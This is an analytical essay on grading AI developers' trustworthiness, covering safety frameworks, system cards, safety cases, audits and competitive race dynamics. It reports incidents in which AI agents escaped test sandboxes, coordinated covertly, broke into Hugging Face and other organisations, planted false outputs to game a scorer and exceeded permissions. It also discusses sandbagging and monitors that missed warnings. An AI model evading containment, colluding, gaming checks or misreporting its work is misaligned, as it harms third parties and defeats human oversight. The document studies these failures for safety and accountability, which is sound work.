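# Degrees of trustworthiness in AI developers, from honest to hostile

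## What does it mean to grade an AI developer's trustworthiness?

AI developers, the organisations that train AI models, also produce most of the evidence about whether those models are safe. Before a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind releases a new model, its own staff test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it might act against the intentions of the people who run it. The company then publishes some of the results, and governments, customers, insurers and the public judge the model largely by that account. The account can be wrong for different reasons, such as the developer botching its tests or lying about them. Grading a developer's trustworthiness means telling such cases apart.

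Outsiders cannot easily repeat an AI developer's own tests. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable, the version open to everyone, blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, and a different Claude model answers the blocked requests. A sceptic who tried to repeat Anthropic's hazard tests on Fable would therefore mostly be testing the blocks. Organisations that want to use Mythos must apply to Anthropic. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, examined the earlier versions and concluded that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, some of which depend on Anthropic's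 internal test frameworks and proprietary methods.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that details of a safeguard can help people get round it. A legal duty to report would not completely close the information gap either. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers have more information than regulators and have it earlier, and that some of what their staff know is hard to convey in any report.

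### The documents that carry the evidence

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Twelve companies had published one by November 2025, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Google DeepMind's framework sets "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend).

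The framework covers all of a company's advanced models, while a system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a single model. Besides a broader Risk Report every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a system card with every release. The results released with Mythos 5.2, for example, cover more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), most of which could be solved only by escaping. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1, Help Net Security reported. These figures come from Anthropic's own tests. Three outside organizations, including the UK AI Security Institute and METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, also tested the underlying model before release.

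A safety case goes further than either document. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear and aviation industries relied on safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them. A developer can follow its framework exactly even if the framework is bad. Buhl and colleagues explain that in a safety case, the developer must also show why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

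Google DeepMind has published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro on the danger of "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. DeepMind argues that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, based on its tests. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) judged that the tests moderately support the claim that the model does poorly on these particular tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in use. They could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case to make any decisions or had written it as research.

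They worked mostly from what DeepMind had published. In an audit, by contrast, an outside party with access to non-public information examines a developer's claims and practices. METR comes close to this with Anthropic. It has reviewed the company's risk reports, and in November 2026 it estimated how much AI speeds up AI research inside the company, after testing an early version of a model that differed from the released one. Developers mostly grant such access voluntarily. Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of the largest developers, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Audits also differ in how much they rely on the developer's word, and Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale for this, the AI Assurance Levels.

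### Able to find the truth, willing to tell it

A developer's trustworthiness depends on both whether it can find out if its model is dangerous and whether it is willing to report the answer. An honest developer can still be bad at testing its model.

Brundage and colleagues draw much the same distinction when they explain why a company's internal tests are not enough. Developers can only partly understand and anticipate the risks of what they build. Their incentives are also misaligned, since the company that judges whether a model is safe profits from releasing it. These problems need different remedies. Outside experts can make up for a lack of skill, but they are not much use if the company withholds the worst test run from them.

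A developer's willingness to report the truth about its models doesn't always match its ability to find it out. Anthropic, for example, disclosed a limit on its ability when it reported that the 5.2 models voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. It is harder to find examples of a developer that knows bad news and keeps it quiet because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding.

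Grading a developer on ability and willingness is not enough, because incentives affect both. Barrett and colleagues warn that confirmation bias, the habit of noticing what fits one's view, can weaken a safety case written by the developer's own employees. Those employees may be skilled and report exactly what they believe, yet believe something false because they hoped it was true. Grading the developer therefore requires asking what it knows, what it wants to be true, and what it intends the reader to believe.

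### Nineteen or twenty-six

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 100 hazardous tasks, such as finding security holes in the software of a power grid. Its safety framework allows release only if the model solves fewer than 20. The developer reports 19 in its system card, but a thorough test would show 26.

The numbers are invented, but the set-up is ordinary. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) bases its whole argument on a suite of hacking exercises with a score threshold. Errors in such a test tend to understate what the model can do. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can prove a model has a dangerous skill by showing the model at work, but proving the skill is absent means ruling out that better prompts or extra training would have brought it out. Testers call bringing out a skill in this way elicitation.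 A score of 19 therefore shows that the model can solve at least 19 tasks, but it is little evidence that the model can't solve the other 81 unless the testers tried hard to elicit the skill. Most ways of trying less hard lower the score, which favours release.

Five kinds of conduct, the grades used from here on, can each put the false 19 on the page.

| Grade | What the developer knows | What it wants to be true | What it intends the reader to believe |
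|---|---|---|---|
| Careless developer | Not that its claim is false; the falsehood comes from poor work | Nothing that explains the error | What it believes itself |
| Pressured developer | That its safety work is thinner than it should be, though not what fuller work would find | That the thin work is enough, because more would cost time or money | That the work was adequate |
| Convenient reasoning | The contrary evidence, which it has sincerely explained away | The claim itself, so it accepts a lower standard of proof for it | What it believes itself |
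| Selective disclosure | The facts that it leaves out | That readers will accept the model | A false conclusion, drawn from true statements |
| Malicious developer | That it has fabricated evidence or built harmful behaviour into the system | Whatever the deception serves | That the evidence or the system is genuine |

In the careless developer's lab, a software tool the model needed had crashed during seven of the tasks. The model failed all seven, nobody read the logs, and everyone assumed 19 was the true score.

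The pressured developer's testers asked for three weeks and got four days. Their managers know that a longer test could well have returned a higher number, though they don't know that the answer is 26. They went ahead because a competitor was about to launch.

In the case of convenient reasoning, the team first counts 26 successes. Surprised, it checks them for mistakes and strikes out seven for arguable reasons, such as a lenient grader or a shortcut by the model that no real attacker could use. Nobody checks the 74 failures as carefully for missed successes, and the team ends up believing that the correct count is 19.

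A developer might run the same test on a model twice, once with the model alone and once with the tools that any serious attacker would give it, and get scores of 19 and 26. The developer practises selective disclosure if its system card reports the 19 and describes it accurately but leaves out the 26.

The malicious developer knows the score is 26 but reports 19. It could also train the model to recognise seven of the tasks and fail them, so that an outsider who reran the test would also get 19.

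A sound developer would have reported 26 and kept the model in-house. The other five all report the same number, so a reader with only the system card can't tell them apart.

### What a grade attaches to

A grade here applies to a particular claim at a particular time, so one company can earn several grades in a single document. Regulators in other industries, by contrast, have long sorted whole firms into types.

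Outside readers already judge system cards piecemeal. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card for the 5.2 models, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model falls short of its second threshold for biological risk and tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment is low, but rejected the company's judgment on a third threshold, which concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. METR had just estimated that AI accelerates such research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. That estimate refers to a newer internal model, though Mowshowitz thinks the two are reasonably close. In the heading for that part, Mowshowitz accuses the company of gaslighting, which would be one of the last two grades. The evidence does not establish that, because people who had sincerely convinced themselves to discount an unwelcome number would have written the same thing.

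The boundaries are unclear in other ways too. A pressured developer that describes its four-day test as "extensive" has started to mislead. Convenient reasoning becomes something worse once a team member says that the failures need checking too and the others decide not to check them. People within a company may also know different things. The testers may know about the 26 while the executive who signs the system card has only seen the 19, in which case the grade depends on whose knowledge one counts. There is probably no clear answer, but it helps to say which people one means.

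The grades are ordered roughly by how far the developer means to mislead, not by harm, so carelessness is not necessarily the least harmful. The model that can solve 26 tasks is equally dangerous however the figure of 19 came about, and plain error can do enormous damage without any deceit. Barrett and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update in July 2024 crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a botched software deployment. Even as a ranking of intent, the order is loose, because the pressured developer knows that its work falls short, while the convenient reasoner, one row down, is sincere.

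### The developer assumption

Arguments for a model's safety usually rely on unproved assumptions about its developer. The developer assumption is whatever a safeguard or argument relies on about the developer's competence and honesty. Authors seldom state it in one place, so readers have to look for it.

The template by Goemans and colleagues, for example, sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to give hackers dangerous help. As part of this argument, the developer has to show that a low score reflects low ability. The template allows for two reasons it might not. The evaluators may not have tried hard enough ("prosaic underelicitation"), or the model may have underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). Claim C8.x is that these two cover all the key sources of underelicitation, but the template leaves this as "an assumption unsupported by evidence".

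The careless developer's crashed tool and the pressured developer's four-day test both fit under the first heading, and the independent review of test records that Goemans and colleagues recommend might well catch both. The other three cases mostly fall outside the list. When a team strikes out seven successes or leaves a whole run out of the system card, elicitation has worked, because the model achieved its 26 successes and the developer lost or hid them afterwards. Elsewhere, Goemans and colleagues call for independent reviews to rule out "material errors" in carrying out or interpreting the test, which could catch the convenient reasoner. They also warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to pick tasks on which the model does badly, and suggest outside validation of the choice. They do not provide for a developer that knows the true score and publishes a different one. That limit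 is reasonable for a template meant to make a developer's reasoning explicit, but it would also apply to a regulator who adopted the template.

Other safety cases make an assumption about what the developer will do later. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) claims that a hypothetical developer's safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is offered. It supports this with the developer's own procedural commitments and the judgement that nobody "outside of the developer" seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. However, the developer itself might be both. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists reasons why a company would depart from its own safety case: compliance may be technically difficult, the monitoring may be expensive, and the case may rule out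 lucrative uses. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes the same worry in the safety argument itself, as a possible objection that someone then has to answer: evidence that staff will not follow the emergency protocol under pressure.

An unstated assumption can also mislead a developer's customers. DeepMind's scheming case covers use inside Google, under Google's oversight. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a trial that reused the case for RobotCorp, a company building its own product on the model. DeepMind had presented the case as proof of inability, meaning the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. The trial found that the case arguably rested on control, meaning the model could not do the harm while Google's staff and systems were monitoring it. RobotCorp would therefore have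 to provide its own monitoring.

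## What does a careless developer get wrong?

In the example of the 100 hazardous tasks, the careless developer reported 19 instead of 26 because a tool had crashed and nobody noticed. Testing the wrong version of the model could have had the same effect. Suppose the team tests a version in March that solves 19 tasks, trains the model for another month, and releases a version that solves 26. The system card names the model and lists a score of 19, and nobody who worked on the card would call any of it untrue.

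The tasks themselves can be faulty. OpenAI uses ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, to measure how well its models can break into software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of them had not been solved by any of the company's models before July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that some of the exercises are impossible because the flaw the model is supposed to exploit turns out to be unusable. If 22 of the 100 tasks in the example were impossible, the model would have solved 19 of the 78 possible tasks, or 24%, and a limit of 20 tasks would be looser than intended.

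OpenAI's grading had the opposite fault and could make a model look stronger than it was. It checked whether a model had obtained the secret answer but not how, so a model that cheated could have passed. Most testing errors make a model look weaker than it is, but a careless developer has no reason to prefer those errors and can't tell from the score alone whether it has overestimated or underestimated the model.

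### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models working through long tasks on their own) escaped from the ExploitGym test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards that it applies in its products so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability, which left the sandbox to contain them.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox and believed that agents inside it could not reach the internet. But the agents could download software packages from an internal service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI also intended the agents to work in isolation, but they shared the package service, which was not designed to keep its users apart. Agents given an impossible task also had no safe way to give up.

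On July 8 an agent stuck on such a task used the service to leave a message for others. METR found that over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim was to learn how ExploitGym scored them so that they could fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that worried them most. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

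OpenAI had missed several warnings. Agents first used the package service as a message board in May, during training. Late that month, an OpenAI team saw an agent doing this and saw agents reach the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 5, after the agents' activity had knocked out the service, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The leaders of that response didn't realize that the agents were talking to one another. Responders rebuilt the service and closed the hole they knew of. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way out.

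OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report of the same day it wrote only that they "could have".

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered a break-in. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not discover until July 20 that the intruders were probably its own agents. It told Hugging Face and made the discovery public a day later.

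OpenAI has since begun to build tighter sandboxes and restrict their connections. It also extended its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes as it works and alerts staff to signs of trouble. OpenAI had such monitors before the incident but did not run them on these tests. It now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

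When OpenAI replayed the July activity with the expanded monitoring in place, the system raised the alarm more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is weak evidence that the monitoring works, since OpenAI had improved it with this incident in mind. A new case in September is stronger evidence. A model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured network, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

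### Four abstraction errors

Before July, different people at OpenAI each knew part of what was happening, and an outside auditor can go wrong in a similar way. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when someone examines one part of a company and treats the finding, which may be accurate for that part, as if it covered the whole company. They describe four ways this happens.

"Portfolio blindness" means examining only the most visible or best-behaved system. A developer runs many models at once, including experimental ones that customers never see. The model mainly responsible for the July incident was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of METR's co-investigators, attributes only about 5% of the activity to the other model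 involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor who thoroughly examined only GPT-5.6 Sol could have described it accurately and still missed most of the danger. Regulators may miss it too, since Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model.

"Configuration drift" makes a test result out of date when the set-up around the model, such as its standing instructions, filters or tools, has changed. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. A developer that tests its model with such protections and removes some of them a week later may therefore be offering something far more dangerous than what it tested.

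A developer can also be wrong about its set-up from the start. In a series of hacking exercises, Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner, Irregular. Three Claude models broke into three real organisations, according to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*. The false instruction made things worse, because in two runs a model recognised that its target was a real company and reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out*.

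Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe whole, which Brundage and colleagues call "non-compositional safety". At OpenAI, each agent had its own sandbox, the package service supplied packages, and the company had trained its models to work in teams, which is useful in a product. Together, these gave more than a thousand agents a place to meet and some practice in cooperating. METR found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Testing one agent in one sandbox would not have revealed this.

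The fourth error, "boundary mismatch", is to assume that a company is well guarded because its product is. The July incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data, but agents read 956 of the company's own stored secrets, such as login credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's internal security had also failed in 2023, when hackers got into its staff forum and took details about the design of its technology, according to Jackson's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024). NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reported that some staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protecting itself. Internal security matters to outsiders because a thief who takes the model can run it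 without any of the safeguards described in the system card.

### Checks that fail and checks that work

A check that only establishes whether a developer is sincere won't catch carelessness. If a regulator has a company's officers sign a statement that their safety claims are true (self-attestation), careless officers will sign in good faith. A safety case built on the developer's own tests is little better, because the argument can be valid while the figure of 19 it starts from is wrong. Before July, OpenAI could have written a sincere safety case for its hacking tests with the validated sandbox as its main evidence. A reviewer who saw only the documents would have had little reason to object.

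The most direct remedy is to repeat the test on the deployed model. A careless developer has done nothing to rig a retest, so an outsider who runs the 100 tasks on the released version, with working tools and without the product's filters, should get a score of about 26. The outsider needs enough tasks, because a model that can solve 26% of such tasks would score 19 or lower on a fresh set of 100 about one time in fifteen by chance. Brundage and colleagues expect even the lower levels of audit to detect some honest errors, but think they are less likely to detect fraud.

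Checklists catch simpler problems. Before each run, someone confirms which version of the model is loaded, that the tools work and that the sandbox can't reach the internet, by testing each one rather than asking a colleague. Testing the sandbox's internet access would probably have exposed the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which got out through previously unknown flaws in the package service.

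When one developer reports an incident, it can prompt others to look for similar ones. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. The earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

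A developer can still report an incident only if somebody notices it. On July 18, a Claude model working through example tasks on live web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* relays the police department's account that Anthropic discovered this on September 28. The department called the delay unacceptable.

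### Is carelessness the mild grade?

Carelessness can do as much damage as lying. OpenAI was trying to measure hacking ability when it caused a real break-in, and California has since sued the company over it. In one respect a careless developer is more dangerous than a lying one. If it believes its model scores 19 when the true score is 26, it sees no need to keep the model away from sensitive systems, whereas a developer that knows the true score can at least do so.

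The better argument for calling carelessness mild is that nobody hides the error, so the evidence survives and someone may find it. OpenAI's inquiry to Hugging Face on July 17 is hard to reconcile with a cover-up. The company later gave METR about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and the agreed scope excluded the events in May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the company's own investigation. METR said OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Outsiders know about the missed warnings in May mainly from OpenAI.

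A model might hide things even when no person does. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained false outputs that agents had planted while looking for ways to fool the scorer. The examples were all small in scale, and OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But a careless developer's records are usually the best evidence of its mistakes, and they are much less useful if the model being tested can falsify them.

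Some of OpenAI's conduct was also probably not careless. The staff who let the run continue on June 27 may have misjudged what they saw. But *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, New York Times, 2026) reported that two employees had warned top executives months before the incident that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees spoke anonymously, and the reporters saw messages containing the warnings. If this account is right, the executives had heard from their own staff that the safety work was too thin and went ahead to meet a release date, which is the conduct of a pressured developer.

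## What does commercial pressure do to safety decisions?

A pressured developer, which knowingly does too little safety work, can keep a dangerous result out of its system card without lying. The easiest way is to stop testing before the result turns up.

In a version of the opening example, the developer plans four weeks of testing on the 100 hazardous tasks but cuts this to one week when a rival announces a launch. In that week the testers run the model with standard prompts and tools, and it solves 19 tasks. They had planned to rewrite the prompts in the second week, which would have raised the score to 22. In the third week, extra training on similar tasks would have raised it to 25, and in the fourth, experienced hackers would have found one more task the model could solve. The framework allows release below 20, so the developer releases the model.

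The score of 19 accurately records what the model did in a week, but the managers know that the testers had three more things to try, each more likely to raise the score than lower it. Repeating the test is a weaker check here than on a careless developer, because an outsider with one week and standard prompts would also get about 19. To catch the problem, the outsider needs the extra time that the developer didn't spend, or at least the original test plan to compare with what the testers did.

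### The race model

Managers who fear an accident may still cut testing if they expect their rivals to do the same. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem.

In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

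Suppose µ = 2 and e = 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Two teams start at complete safety, and one considers cutting its safety by 0.01. The cut raises its chance of winning by 0.005 (0.01 divided by µ), and winning is worth 1 more than losing, so the expected gain is 0.005. The team wins half the time, and the cut adds a 0.01 risk of disaster when it does, so the expected loss is also 0.005 and the team has no reason to cut safety.

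With four teams, the cut still gains a team 0.005. But each team now wins only a quarter of the time, so the expected loss falls to 0.0025 and cutting is worthwhile. It remains worthwhile until safety has dropped to 0.5, where a win is worth only half as much. At that point no team can gain by changing its safety level alone, so the teams are in a Nash equilibrium. In general, the equilibrium safety level is s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams and s can't exceed 1. Below that limit, safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

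The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for µ = 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Four teams, e = 1 | Four teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 60% | 36% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 61% | 39% |

Surprisingly, the race in the model becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' capability. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. When every team's capability is public and enmity (e) is 1, the leader's safety equals its lead (up to 1), so a lead of 0.4 means a 60% chance of disaster. The race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. But making every team's capability public can be safer than each team knowing only its own when enmity is low and capability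 counts for little.

This result concerns what rivals know about each other's capabilities, so it could be an argument against publishing everything, but not against showing safety evidence to a regulator. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The public has good reason to want that number, but Anthropic's competitors can also use it to judge how fast they have to move.

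Enmity, in the model's sense, can exist without malice or greed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and this view would count as enmity however well-founded it is. Fear of a reckless rival has much the same effect, because it makes losing worse. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that companies keep building because of both commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

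The model has one race and one winner, whereas real developers release competing AI models every few weeks. It also omits customers who might pay more for a safer product, which would make the race safer, and bystanders onto whom a company could shift part of the harm, which would make it more dangerous. Each team in the model knows exactly how much risk it is taking, while the pressured developer in the example avoided finding out. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the reason a team cuts safety even though it fears disaster as much as anyone still applies to real developers.

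### What employees report

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its safety framework and overseen the reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks is needed, and that it relies on releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He wants precautions closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

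OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and monitoring its models more closely during training, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

Robinson was unusually well placed to judge because he oversaw the documents outsiders rely on. But he blames "unimpeded optimism" as well as haste. Managers who sincerely expect to fix each problem as it arises don't think their safety work is inadequate, so their conduct is closer to convenient reasoning. OpenAI may well employ both these managers and others who know their safety work is inadequate.

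In November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest models. The report, relayed in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, drew on more than two dozen sources. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. They worried that rewarding a model for passing tests during training also teaches it to game them, and that models increasingly hide their reasoning, which would make short tests even less informative than they used to be.

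Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* notes that Axios did not name them or include the executives' response to that charge. On the wider concerns, OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

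A fear about what executives will do is weak evidence of their past conduct. It matters more for judging the company later, because if one of these models does serious harm after release, the company will find it hard to claim that nobody had warned it.

### A cancelled model and a six-week delay

Developers do sometimes slow down. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it because of results from its own tests. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, didn't always report accurately what it had done, and exceeded the permissions users had given it. The timing must have been inconvenient, because OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models.

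This is good evidence that OpenAI acts on some of the bad results it finds, but weaker evidence that it looks hard enough for them. A developer under pressure saves time by looking less. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act on these faults, because a coding assistant that misreports its work is a poor product.

The record on the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, is mixed. OpenAI slowed its release over the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI then planned to limit the most powerful of these capabilities to trusted testers at first. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. But 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), which argues for binding rules, states that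 the model recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and that the testers told OpenAI before the release that they couldn't tell whether it was safe. If this account is accurate, OpenAI released the model knowing that its safety evidence was thin.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of its next model's training (pretraining) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

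The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that didn't go far enough. The delay applies to one stage of one model, so it need not push back everything that follows by six weeks. Anthropic's security staff still get six weeks to work, but the world gets very little extra time to prepare.

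Outsiders can't easily check even the six-week delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. But Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its October share prospectus. As Tech Trenches concedes, this makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

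The delay also seems to have done Anthropic little harm so far. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Funds that track a stock index had to buy them that day, which may explain part of the rise, but investors clearly didn't treat the delay as a disaster. The decision to hold back Mythos from February to June was a bigger sacrifice. Amodei thinks it probably gave up a good part of a lead of several months.

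### Promises, vetoes and common rules

The race model shows why a promise to be careful tends to fail. In the earlier example with four teams, e = 1 and nobody knowing any team's capability, every team would like a promise of complete safety to hold. If all four kept it, each would have a 25% chance of building a working AI, compared with 12.5% in the equilibrium, and there would be no risk of disaster. But each team also has a reason to break the promise, because cutting its own safety to 0.75 while the others kept theirs would raise its chance to about 28% and lower each other team's chance to about 21%.

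In early 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over safety limits, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Some safety commitments include exceptions for competition. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has let it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, 80,000 Hours reports.

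In July 2026, 1,224 employees at the leading developers signed a letter saying that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

An internal veto has a different weakness, which is that whoever controls the testing schedule controls whether the veto can be used. Suppose the developer in the example lets its head of safety block any model that solves 20 tasks or more. If testing ends after one week with a score of 19, even a brave and independent head of safety cannot block the model. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can stop a release once the tests have returned a bad result.

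A rule that required the full four weeks from every competitor would remove the advantage of stopping after one. In the model, the most capable team still wins when all teams are equally safe, so no team loses its place because of a common minimum. But the rule has to specify the work, because a law that only holds developers to their own frameworks lets each of them choose the number of weeks.

Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and evaluators inside the companies who have nearly as much access as employees. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that anyone can write risk-report requirements that a determined company couldn't game.

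US rules would not bind Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the US, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow American work closely, for instance by training on the outputs of US models. If US developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to follow. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. Three more weeks of testing is a much smaller demand, and would fit within even a six-month lead.

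### The antitrust objection

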